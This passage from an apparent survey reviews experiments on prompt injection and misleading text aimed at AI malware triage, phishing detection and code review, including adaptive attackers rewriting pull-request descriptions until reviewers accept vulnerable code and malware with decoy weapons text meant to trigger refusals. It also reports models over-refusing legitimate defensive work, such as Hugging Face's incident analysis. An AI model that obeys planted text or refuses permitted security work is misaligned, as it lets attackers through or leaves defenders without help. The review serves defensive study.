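The success of these attacks depends heavily on the model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that read cloud computing logs and run commands to repair faults. Each model received 32 attack texts, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. When instructed not to carry out repairs, most models stopped running the command entirely, but Llama still ran it in 30.0% of trials. These assistants were supposed to find and apply fixes, so a planted command could look like a legitimate result of the task, whereas an order to change the verdict does not look like a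 normal result of triage.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments show that results can also vary widely for the same models. He wrote 20 harmless Linux programs and gave them to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without text resembling an instruction. The models proposed an unsafe action that the text called for in 35 of 40 cases when the text was present, and never when it was absent. In a later test with 16 other programs and output from three real reverse-engineering tools, the text reached the same two models in all 32 sessions, but neither proposed the action.

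Part of the difference may come from how the evidence was presented. The later test supplied it as structured records, whereas the prompts that led to the 35 unsafe proposals mixed the program's text with everything else. But the earlier test still produced 15 unsafe proposals when the text was marked as data, so presentation is probably not the whole explanation. The programs and the task also changed. In both tests, Santos-Grueiro measured proposed actions rather than verdicts on malware, so neither result shows how often a malicious file would pass as benign.

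Santos-Grueiro also found that a false string in a program can mislead without a persuasive story, because three analysis tools can each display it and appear to provide three separate pieces of evidence. The two models wrote draft reports on programs that contained a false sign of some capability. When the drafts drew on all three tools, they cited enough records for a simple checking program to accept the false claim in all 32 cases, compared with none when they drew on only one tool.

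These studies support the claim that false evidence can mislead a model that ignores a plain command. Choi and colleagues, Pandey and Bhujang, and Canale each observed this within a single experiment. Commands remain a threat, however, because their success rates range from zero to more than 80% depending on the model, the task and how the harness presents the evidence.

### Phishing emails and websites

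Phishing, in which an attacker imitates a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money, is another common subject of triage. The attacker writes the whole message or page, and so controls nearly all the evidence. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 can detect phishing emails with more than 90% accuracy, but that attackers can still use injected text, rewording and changes of language against them.

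Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, ran a more detailed test on websites. They built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and put each of 25 messages in each of eight places, for 2,000 pages in total. Four models received each page's source code, a screenshot and the web address. The models had identified every page correctly in five trials without the added messages, so almost all their mistakes on the altered pages can be attributed to the messages.

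With a basic prompt, the messages succeeded against GPT-5 on 39.9% of the pages, Gemma 3 27B on 64.7%, Grok 4 Fast on 65.1% and Llama 4 Maverick on 84.7%. Koide and colleagues counted any answer other than a valid "phishing" verdict as a success for the attacker, including refusals and output that software could not read, so fewer pages were wrongly called legitimate than these figures suggest.

False claims that a page had a legitimate purpose were more effective than any of the other four kinds of message, succeeding on 58.3% of pages with GPT-5 and 97.3% with Grok. Each page requested the password to a famous service from an address made of random letters, which was enough evidence to reject the claims. The models gave too much weight to the page's description of itself, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted a program's description even though its suspicious functions were visible.

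Commands worked less often than false claims but still succeeded on many pages. The successful commands included messages that assigned the model a different role. This is further evidence that models can resist the most familiar commands and still follow others.

Koide and colleagues also tried 25 real phishing sites that a public scanning service had observed on the same day. All four models recognised all 25. The researchers then made copies with added messages, which misled GPT-5 on 52.0% of the copies and the other three models on 67.1% to 77.8%. The effect was therefore not a product of the simplified pages. These rates don't show that real sites are easier to disguise than imitation ones, because this test used only three of the five kinds of message, including the false claims of a legitimate purpose. The test also doesn't measure how often real phishing sites contain such messages,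 because the researchers added them all.

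## Experiments on AI code review, and why their results disagree

Code review is the inspection of source code before a project accepts it. An AI reviewer looks partly for vulnerabilities, mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Someone who wants a vulnerability to pass review can add a reassuring comment, much as malware authors add false descriptions to their programs. In one large experiment, such comments made almost no difference to AI reviewers. In other experiments, false reassurance caused at least some AI reviewers to miss most vulnerabilities.

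### A large test with almost no effect

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested eight models on 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java. Thornton wrote each program to contain exactly one known vulnerability, then prepared up to eight versions that differed only in their comments. Some comments were accurate or neutral, and others were meant to hide the vulnerability, such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code.

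The experiment included 9,366 evaluations, but the main result comes from about 1,500 of them. These compare each model's answers on programs without comments to its answers on the same programs with one set of misleading comments.

| Model | Found without comments | Found with misleading comments | Detections lost | Detections gained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
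| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

Detection changed by between -4 and +5 percentage points, and none of the changes is statistically significant. (Thornton reports them as changes in the miss rate, from -5 to +4.)

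The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which suits this design because each program is compared with itself. The test counts only the programs on which the model's answer changed. For example, DeepSeek Chat lost one detection and gained five. If the comments had no effect, each of these six changes was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. Six tosses split 5 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, in 14 of 64 possible sequences, which gives the p-value of 0.219. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

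With only 100 programs, the test can easily miss a real effect. Losing five detections and gaining none would give a p-value of 0.063, yet Thornton considers five points enough to matter in practice. Llama 3.3 changed its answer on 23 programs, and at least 17 of those changes would have had to be losses, a net loss of at least 11 points, for the result to be significant.

The totals across all eight models are more convincing than any single test. With the misleading comments, the models lost 48 detections and gained 53. These aren't 101 independent events, because the models judged the same programs, but there is no sign that detection fell overall.

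These results also don't show that the models ignored the comments. The three open-weight models changed their answers on 22 to 29 of the 100 programs, though Thornton ran each combination only once, so some of these changes may be variation between runs. The comments may also have misled a model about some programs and made it more suspicious of others, with the two effects cancelling out.

Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of comment, on the first 30 programs only. When Thornton compared the same programs with and without these comments, the effect on detection was close to zero. The comments had seemed at first to raise detection by 2 to 11 points because these 30 programs were easier than the rest. Without any comments, the commercial models had found 98.0% of the vulnerabilities in them, compared with 90.5% in the other 70.

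### Lost detections and lost guesses

Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) reported much larger effects in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*. They tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in line with existing beliefs, using 247 real files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed such vulnerabilities. They asked four models about each file in five ways, ranging from saying that the file contained a particular kind of bug to saying that it did not.

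They also checked by hand whether each model had identified the real vulnerability or flagged the file for some other reason. The table covers only the vulnerable files.

| Model | Flagged, neutral request | Flagged, told there was no bug | Real flaw identified, neutral request | Real flaw identified, told there was no bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
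| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

The main result is that the false assurance reduced the share of files flagged by 16 to 94 percentage points. But with a neutral request, the models also flagged 68% to 97% of the fixed files, so a flag was weak evidence of a vulnerability. DeepSeek V3's flag rate fell by 43 points, but its rate of correct identifications fell by fewer than 4, because most of the flags it dropped were for something other than the real vulnerability. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, missed most of the real vulnerabilities they had identified with the neutral request.

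This explains part of the disagreement with Thornton, who counted a detection only if the answer contained a keyword for that program's particular vulnerability. That measure is closer to the right-hand columns of the table, where two of the four models hardly changed. But it can credit a model for merely repeating a word from a misleading comment, although Thornton found only one such case in an audit of 14 answers. Thornton's benchmark also contains no safe programs, so it cannot show whether a model finds fault with everything.

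The two experiments also put the false claim in different places. Thornton put it in the code, where an attacker could write it, and Mitropoulos and colleagues put it in the request, which normally comes from the defender. It is more reasonable for a model to rely on what the person requesting the review says than on a comment by the code's author.

Mitropoulos and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the claims came from the attacker. They submitted vulnerable code to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, as pull requests, which are proposed changes with a title and a description, and presented each change as a security improvement. Copilot recommended accepting six of the 34 requests and gave a mixed answer on another six, for a combined rate of 35%. When the researchers told it to ignore the descriptions, it recognised the problem in all 12. The 35% rate probably overstates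 the general risk, because the 34 cases were the ones all four models had missed in the first experiment.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Thornton wrote the misleading comments once, without changing them in response to a model's answers the way an adaptive attacker would. *When AI Agrees Too Much*, a revised and retitled version of the study by Mitropoulos and colleagues, best compares fixed and adaptive attacks because it tests both on the same code and the same reviewers.

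The revised version covers 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects. In each test, a pull request undid the fix for one vulnerability. Claude Code reviewed 17 of these requests and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed 16.

| Text that accompanied the change | Result |
|---|---|
| No misleading text | 4 of 33 changes accepted |
| Fixed templates | One extra acceptance in 264 tests, which a repeat did not confirm |
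| Text written for the particular change, without feedback | 15 of 33 accepted |
| Text revised after each rejection, up to ten times | 32 of 33 accepted |

An adaptive attacker also gets more attempts, so some of the successes could be luck. To check this, the researchers resubmitted the rejected changes ten times each without any misleading text, and the reviewers accepted only 18 of 290 submissions. The researchers also took the 17 changes that had passed only after revision and generated ten new descriptions for each, without using the reviewers' feedback. The reviewers accepted at least one new description for seven of the 17 changes, but none of those descriptions passed all five repeat reviews. Extra attempts therefore explain some of the adaptive attacker's success, but feedback clearly adds to it.

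In a separate study also called *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that an adaptive attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of four vulnerability detectors, while a single fixed comment succeeded 3% to 17% of the time.

These results fit well with Thornton's. In all three studies, fixed text had little effect when the attacker supplied it, and Thornton acknowledges that an attacker who could try repeatedly against a known model might do better. The best-supported explanation for the highest success rates is therefore that those attackers adapted their text instead of keeping it fixed. This cannot explain why fixed text sometimes has a large effect when it comes from the person requesting the review or from another tool.

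### Claims that a model could check

Thornton suggests that code review resists false comments because the model can check them against the code itself, whereas a model that grades scientific papers, for example, has less to check a claim against.

Thornton's own results give little support to the idea that checking comments against the code protected the models. One set of comments misdescribed the visible code, so a model could have caught the error by reading the next few lines. The comments in the main comparison relied more on reviews and protections that the model could not see. If checking protected the models, the misdescriptions should have done less harm. But all five commercial models found slightly fewer vulnerabilities with them than without comments, by about one to four points. These differences are too small to show harm, but they are no smaller than those for the uncheckable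 claims.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models respond to claims they can check against the function they are given. They took real C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs vulnerable functions with their fixed versions, and gave models notes that appeared to come from a static analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others falsely said that a missing safety check was present or that an existing check was missing. The whole study covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 evaluations.

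False assurances lowered the detection of vulnerable functions by 11 points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. The models looked for a check and found it when a note described it as missing, but were much less likely to look when a note described it as present.

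The models could probably have checked these claims. In a preliminary test, the DeepSeek model made 337 statements about the structure of short Python programs, and all were correct. C functions are harder, but Liu and Gao also found that the model's errors in reviewing them were mostly omissions and poor judgments, with few misreadings of the code. The ability to check a claim therefore protects a model only if the model uses it. Liu and Gao's false notes may also have been more persuasive than Thornton's comments because they seemed to come from a trusted tool rather than the code's author.

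A model can also fail to check code even when nobody has made a claim about it. In *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) studied code that resembles a well-known routine but contains a small change that alters its result. They suspected that a model would recognise the routine and assume its usual result without working through the details.

The researchers inserted ten altered routines into 50 short Python functions written by a language model, then asked three models to predict each program's output. As a control, they also inserted the unaltered routines.

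| Model | Original program | With familiar routine | With altered routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% correct | 93.5% correct | 8.9% correct |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% correct | 77.2% correct | 17.1% correct |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% correct | 88.2% correct | 24.1% correct |

The control shows that the extra code was not too complicated for the models. Replacing the names in the routines with random strings changed the result only a little, so the models were responding mainly to the structure of the code. The effect also persisted after the researchers translated the routines into C, Rust and Go.

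These figures do not measure how often models overlook small bugs in general, because Bernstein and colleagues chose altered routines that had already fooled GPT-4o. Only about 8% to 9% of their attempts to produce such a routine succeeded. The models are old, and the main test excluded models that reason at length before answering. The models also had to predict a program's output rather than look for vulnerabilities, and a defender could get the right output by running the program. The experiment does show that a model can make a confident mistake even when it is given all the evidence.

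### Stronger and weaker models

Stronger models seem to resist fixed reassurance better. When Mitropoulos and colleagues extended their first experiment to six models, the claim that a file contained no bug cut Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate by 6.9 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 93.5. Thornton's results do not follow this pattern, since the weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, found five more vulnerabilities with the misleading comments than without them.

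*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison with Thornton's study, because three of its eight models appear in both. The researchers kept the code the same and changed the information in the request about the code's author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier scan. For each kind of information, they compared a reassuring version with an alarming one. Using the same paired test as Thornton, they found significant differences in 133 of 144 comparisons.

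In the comparison closest to Thornton's, the request said that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. The results on C and C++ code for the three shared models were:

- GPT-5.2 found almost exactly as many vulnerabilities after a "safe" verdict as after a neutral request. Thornton's comments cost it about one point.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro found 4 points fewer after a "safe" verdict than after a "vulnerable" one. Thornton found no net change.
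- Llama 3.3 found 41 points fewer after a "safe" verdict than after a "vulnerable" one. Thornton found a net loss of one point.

The studies nearly agree on the two commercial models but disagree sharply about Llama 3.3. Model strength cannot explain that disagreement, because both studies tested the same model. Part of the gap comes from the study design, since Shahriar and colleagues compared two opposite claims while Thornton compared a false claim with no comment. The code and the source of the claim also differed.

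Other changes in the request did affect commercial models. Emphasising the consequences of false alarms instead of those of a missed vulnerability reduced detection by 21 points for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An outside attacker does not normally write that part of the request, but the result shows that a defender's own wording can affect detection more than many deliberate attacks do.

Shahriar and colleagues also found that when a change in the request raised or lowered the detection rate, the false alarm rate moved in the same direction by almost as much, an average of 0.99 points for every point of detection. The models became more or less likely to call code vulnerable without getting better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 newly flagged nine vulnerable functions but correctly identified the flaw in only two of them.

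Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate differed by less than one point between when the request described the code's author as a senior security engineer and when it described them as a new junior developer. But the model missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was described as senior, and 15 others only when the author was described as junior. The many changed answers in Thornton's open models could be a similar case.

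### Kinds of bug and kinds of code

Shahriar and colleagues sorted 14 common classes of vulnerability into two groups. Those in the first are visible in a single line, such as a command that copies data without checking its length. Those in the second become apparent only when the reader follows a value or an object through the whole function. Information about the author changed detection by an average of 8.6 points for the first group and 17.0 for the second. An earlier verdict changed it by 10.5 and 16.8 points, respectively. The researchers suggest that a model is less certain about a subtle flaw, so a weak hint is enough to change its answer.

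In one exception to this pattern, emphasising the downsides of false alarms affected both groups about equally, by 25.7 and 24.8 points, so strong pressure can apparently make models miss obvious bugs too.

The 34 vulnerabilities that all four models missed in the experiment by Mitropoulos and colleagues support the same conclusion. Most involved subtle conditions, such as an off-by-one comparison. They included 23 of the 99 memory errors in the C files but only 11 of the 148 flaws in web code. Models often miss subtle bugs in the neutral condition too, so reassurance may not have caused every failure. Still, these cases suggest that a test made up of easily recognised flaws will underestimate the problem.

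Thornton's benchmark has many such flaws. The commercial models found nearly all of its injection vulnerabilities, in which a program treats a user's input as a command. The benchmark's programs are also only 15 to 60 lines long, while half of the files Mitropoulos and colleagues used had more than 700 lines, and a typical fix changed five lines.

The existing studies do not establish that models resist false claims in artificial code but accept them in real code, because they cannot separate the origin of the code from its length or the subtlety of its bugs. Bernstein and colleagues found one of the largest effects using short, artificial functions, so artificial code does not in itself protect a model. Liu and Gao, and Shahriar and colleagues, both used single functions from real projects, so length alone cannot explain the disagreement.

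### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The data most clearly support the attacker's adaptation as an explanation for the disagreement, followed by the subtlety of the bug. Stronger models seem to resist fixed text better, but Claude Code's reviews show that an adaptive attacker can still succeed against capable models. There is little evidence that a claim does less harm because a model could check it. Nobody has isolated the effect of using real code or the effect of the claim's source.

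A better experiment would pair each real vulnerability with a short, artificial program that has the same flaw. It would also include a patched version of every program, so that researchers could tell whether a reviewer was detecting flaws or flagging everything. The same false claim would appear in a comment, in the review request or in a tool's report, and only some claims could be checked against the code shown. Researchers would test each program with a fixed claim, a claim written for that program, and an adaptive attacker with a set number of attempts. Another attacker would get the same number of attempts but no feedback.

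To measure ordinary variation, the researchers would need to have the model review every program several times without any false claim. They should count a detection only when the model identifies the actual flaw, and report lost and gained detections separately as well as the net change. They would also need more than 100 programs. If a model changed its answers as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Thornton's test, about 250 vulnerable programs would give an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of five points. A model as changeable as Llama 3.3 would require about 700.

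## Refusals and overload in deployed models

In the code review experiments, the models nearly always gave an answer, even if it was wrong. Deployed models sometimes give no answer because a guardrail stops them, or judge a file after reading only part of it. Whether malware then gets through depends largely on how the harness handles a missing answer or one based on part of the file.

### How a refusal can pass for a clean result

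A guardrail can replace a model's answer with a refusal even when the model was able to analyse the file. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, shows how software could overlook such a refusal. When a safety classifier declines a request to a recent Claude model, the developer's software receives the HTTP success code instead of an error. If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the answer is empty. A separate field gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and another usually names the policy area, such as cyber or biological harm.

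Suppose a harness blocks a software package only if the answer contains the word "malicious". If the answer is empty, the package goes through and the log records a successful request. Checking the field that gives the reason for stopping easily avoids this mistake, but the developer has to know to check it.

A classifier can also interrupt an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, which is sensible in general, but in malware triage that text may be an unfinished warning.

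The underlying weakness has been known since at least 2024, when *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* described attacks that trigger a safeguard so that it blocks other users' legitimate requests.

### One captured file, several routes

Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, tested this in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (2026) with a real sample, a package from a recent wave of the Shai-Hulud worm. The package's malicious script ran on installation. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems, which seemed designed to provoke a refusal, as in the Hades and GuardBreaker cases.

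Cohen gave the same file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces (APIs, which other software uses to call a model), Claude Code, and a local machine.

- Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis by every route.
- Google's Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but a guardrail blocked its answer through the API.
- ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all finished the analysis and pointed out both the planted text and the hidden code.

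A successful trial of Gemini in the chatbot would have misled anyone choosing a model for automated triage, because scanners normally use the API.

The planted text had not misled the blocked models. Cohen watched some answers as they appeared, and they described the suspicious code and even the planted text before the guardrail replaced them with a refusal. Cohen attributes the difference between the models to whether a guardrail was in place, but OpenAI uses guardrails too, so it is safer to say that none intervened in ChatGPT's case.

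Cohen also points out that a guardrail checking a whole file at once will react to the text wherever it appears. Position matters more for an agent that reads a file in order, because it may stop before it reaches any code.

The article covers one file and reports no test of it without the opening text, so the malware alone might have triggered Claude's guardrail. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, lists malware analysis among the tasks that the company's safety classifiers may interrupt.

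### Changes since June

No one has publicly retested Cohen's file, so it is uncertain whether Claude would still refuse it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic made the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 less restrictive than those on Claude Fable 5 and expected them to intervene about 85% less often. This change could affect the result, but the forecast covers interventions of all kinds, so the reduction for malware analysis could be larger or smaller.

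Developers can also set Anthropic's API to automatically retry a refused request on another Claude model, a feature still in beta in November. The second model may be less capable, so a harness should record which model answered. Anthropic recommends no second model for some policy areas, and in those areas the refusal stands under the default setting.

Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output in three policy areas, including biological harm, because it measures few false positives there. It does not charge for early cyber refusals, which suggests that its classifiers still refuse security work by mistake more often than work in those three areas.

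None of these changes affects Gemini's API.

### Refusals that nobody provoked

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company wanted models to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

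Older models also refused legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none of those about log analysis. The researchers counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so outright refusals were rarer than these figures suggest.

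Telling the models that the work was authorised increased refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the others. Removing those mentions from the first group lowered its rate to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often make the same claim. If newer models behave this way, a developer who tells an AI analyst that it is "authorised to analyse threats" could make it refuse more often.

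For the more recent *Choose your fighter*, Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of Anthropic and OpenAI models with reasoning settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. Each model had to judge whether 80,054 log records came from a real company or a simulation. The records were simulated, and a model scored up to 100 points according to how confident it was of that. Talos prompted each model to act as four different kinds of security analyst and repeated the test five times.

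OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a median score of 96.25 at its highest reasoning setting, but each set of four reviews took about 34 minutes and cost $55. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 58.25 at its lowest setting, taking about three minutes and costing 39 cents. Luna scored lower at every higher setting, so more reasoning did not reliably help. Spotting simulated logs takes many of the skills used in an investigation, but these scores do not measure how well a model recognises an attack.

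The missing answers matter more for triage than the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals or guardrail blocks at its two lowest settings, one at the next, then four, then five at the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often answered in the wrong format, as it did in 15 of 29 attempts at its highest setting. A harness that expects a particular format may be unable to use such an answer, even if the analysis is good.

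Talos left Fable out of the comparison because guardrails had blocked 21 of 31 attempts in early testing. It stresses that the account belonged to Anthropic's programme for verified defenders, which relaxes some guardrails. But the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists only Opus and Sonnet models as covered before October 2026, so Fable probably had its ordinary guardrails. The blocked attempts are therefore weak evidence that verification fails to help.

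### Misleading comments in Cloudflare's test

Cloudflare runs customers' scripts, called Workers, on its network and checks them for abuse. In March 2026, its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of repetitive comments in several languages, meant to convince an AI reviewer that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the experiment that followed.

The researchers scattered varying numbers of similar comments through 100 known malicious or abusive scripts. They then asked seven unnamed models for verdicts, making 18,400 calls in all. Without added comments, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average.

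A few comments sometimes helped the attacker. With 20 comments, the detection rate of one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%. A thousand comments often had the opposite effect, because several models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. Another cheap model's detection rate rose to 91%, and one flagship model's rose from 67% to 76%. Since all 100 scripts were harmful, these increases do not show that the models became more accurate. They might also have flagged harmless scripts with the same comments.

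Cloudflare also sorted the results by how much of each file the comments took up. Average detection was 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file and about 99% when they made up more than 25%. The company concludes that sparse comments are the most effective, but file size could explain much of this pattern, since the same 20 comments take up a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one. The models missed most large malicious files and caught nearly all small ones, regardless of the comments. The fall from 90% to 67% is better evidence that comments can mislead a model, because the same scripts were tested with and without them.

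### What the harness cuts off and what the model misses

File size affected detection much more than comments did. The detection rate was close to 100% for scripts under 500 kilobytes and 12% to 18% for those over 3 megabytes. Many of the large scripts contained a little malicious code among thousands of lines from legitimate software libraries.

The drop could have two causes. If the harness trims a file to fit the context window, the model never receives the part that was cut, and a model that is better at detecting malicious code would do no better. If the whole file fits but the model misses the malicious lines, a better model or a more specific question might help.

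Cloudflare trimmed 47 of the 100 scripts. The models' limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes, so no model could have received a script over 3 megabytes whole. The 12% to 18% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the drop came from overlooked code. But Cloudflare also reports that models with the largest windows missed malicious code surrounded by library code, including code that sent data out through Telegram, so overlooking is probably a real problem.

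The researchers also compared different scripts, rather than enlarging a small malicious script with library code and testing it again. The large scripts may therefore have been harder to recognise for reasons other than their size.

Even a model that receives the whole file may return an unusable answer. Two flagship models sometimes produced garbled text or refusals when a file contained 1,000 or more comments. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its analysis of comment share, so the detection rates in that analysis cover only answers that a harness could have used.

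A harness can always detect when it has trimmed a file, and it can check whether an answer is empty or malformed. It should not report a file as benign in any of these cases. It can also cut recognisable library code first, as Cloudflare recommends, instead of dropping the end of the file. But if the model overlooks a few lines and confidently answers "benign", the error can't be detected from the answer, so finding it requires a second check of the file itself.

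### Choosing the guardrails or repairing the harness

Cisco Talos argued in an August 2026 newsletter, and at greater length in *The Safety Penalty*, that security teams should choose their own guardrails and run them in their own harness. A refusal during a live attack delays the response even if the harness handles it correctly, because a person then has to do the work. Attackers avoid that delay by picking a model with few restrictions. A provider can also change its policy or model without notice and break a procedure that worked the day before.

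Talos still wants guardrails, but thinks each team should set them according to the threats it faces and be able to lift one temporarily for authorised work. A team could host its own model, rent capacity from a company that adds no guardrails, or keep a commercial model and automatically send refused requests to a less restricted one. Hosting a model takes expensive hardware and specialists. Hugging Face could switch quickly because running such models is its business, and Talos acknowledges that most organisations could not.

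The argument depends partly on Talos's claim that downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best commercial ones at reasoning. Talos's comparison of 66 combinations included only Anthropic and OpenAI models, so it provides no evidence for that claim. If the gap still matters, a team that switches from commercial to downloadable models will get fewer refusals but make more mistakes.

Cohen and ESET focus on the harness. Cohen advises treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to conventional static analysis, a sandbox or a person. ESET adds that no single model should have sole authority to decide that code is safe. This approach keeps the provider's protections against misuse. Guardrails had blocked Hugging Face's investigation, but the company wrote that the experience was no argument against having them on commercial models.

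Repairing the harness also covers failures that an unrestricted model doesn't prevent. A team with its own unrestricted model still has to deal with trimmed files, malformed answers and outages, and a harness that treats all of these as unfinished work handles them together with refusals. The further checks can be simple. Cohen's sample was supposed to contain only type definitions but ran a script on installation, and a basic rule can flag that mismatch without any model. Schneier on Security notes that the forbidden text does nothing to stop conventional detection rules.

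Rechecking refused files becomes difficult at high volume. If a service sends 10,000 files a day to a model that refuses 1% of them, 100 files need another check. At the 34.3% refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues found for malware analysis, 3,430 files would need one. Automated tools could handle many of these, but people could not. An attacker could also fill the queue by provoking refusals, much as a flood of false alerts does.

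The two approaches are compatible, and Talos's idea of rerouting refused requests is itself a change to the harness. Every team that uses AI triage should make sure a missing answer never counts as a pass. Teams that rely on a model during live attacks also have good reason to keep a second model tested and ready.

### Looser access and the risk of misuse

Guardrails hinder defenders because defenders and attackers ask for similar things. An analyst and someone trying to improve a piece of malware might both ask how it stays hidden. Relaxing the guardrails for everyone would help both. Talos replies that attackers already have unrestricted models, but attackers could still do harm with the strongest commercial models, and the more advanced those models are, the more attackers would gain from unrestricted access to them.

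AI companies have responded by checking who their users are. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had faced high refusal rates. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, published on 10 August, announced that approved defenders could use GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests. This tier, Daybreak Blue, covers malware analysis.

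OpenAI's figures suggest that removing the outer guardrails need not help attackers much. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports tests on sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with general access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI keeps in a separate tier, completed 95%. Because the requests were for advanced offensive work, the small difference between general and Daybreak Blue access may not hold for simpler tasks, such as changing existing malware.

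Anthropic has offered three tiers of access since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, includes malware analysis and incident response. Individuals must show government identification, and organisations their registration details. The higher tiers cover authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest together with the US government. Anthropic may turn applicants down if it sees a risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. Every tier prohibits uses such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approved users may still have some requests refused.

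These conditions have drawbacks for defenders. Anthropic normally retains data from the programme to look for misuse, whereas Hugging Face was glad that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its own systems. A company that wants to build a security product for customers needs separate approval, and as of December Anthropic was not yet accepting products that let customers prompt the model. Stolen access to a verified account would also be valuable to an attacker, so from 15 December 2026 Defense Access requires phishing-resistant logins and bans long-lived access keys.

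Luta Security argues for giving defenders broad access as fast as possible, because guardrails make vulnerabilities harder to find but do not fix them. That is a good reason to approve defenders quickly, but not to skip checking who they are.

Verified access is also poorly suited to the decoys found so far, because it relaxes guardrails on cybersecurity, while the text in Cohen's file and GuardBreaker's script was about weapons. A verified analyst could have permission to examine malware and still get a refusal because the malware contains a weapons request. These programmes may prevent refusals like those Hugging Face met, but when a file is built to provoke a refusal, the harness still needs to send it for another check.

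## Whether attackers can recognise an AI analyst or rehearse against one

Malware authors who have written for AI readers were probably guessing. Nothing in the published cases suggests that they knew which model would read the file, or whether any model would. Attackers could do better by recognising an AI analyst while it works and showing it something harmless, or by rehearsing, testing their malware privately against a similar analyst until it passes.

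### Reading a file and running it

Nothing in a file executes during static analysis, so the file's code cannot check who or what is analysing it. A model, a person and an antivirus engine all receive the same bytes. An attacker can include text that affects only a model, as in GuardBreaker's comment, but a person or an antivirus engine can also detect that text, which may reveal that the file is malicious.

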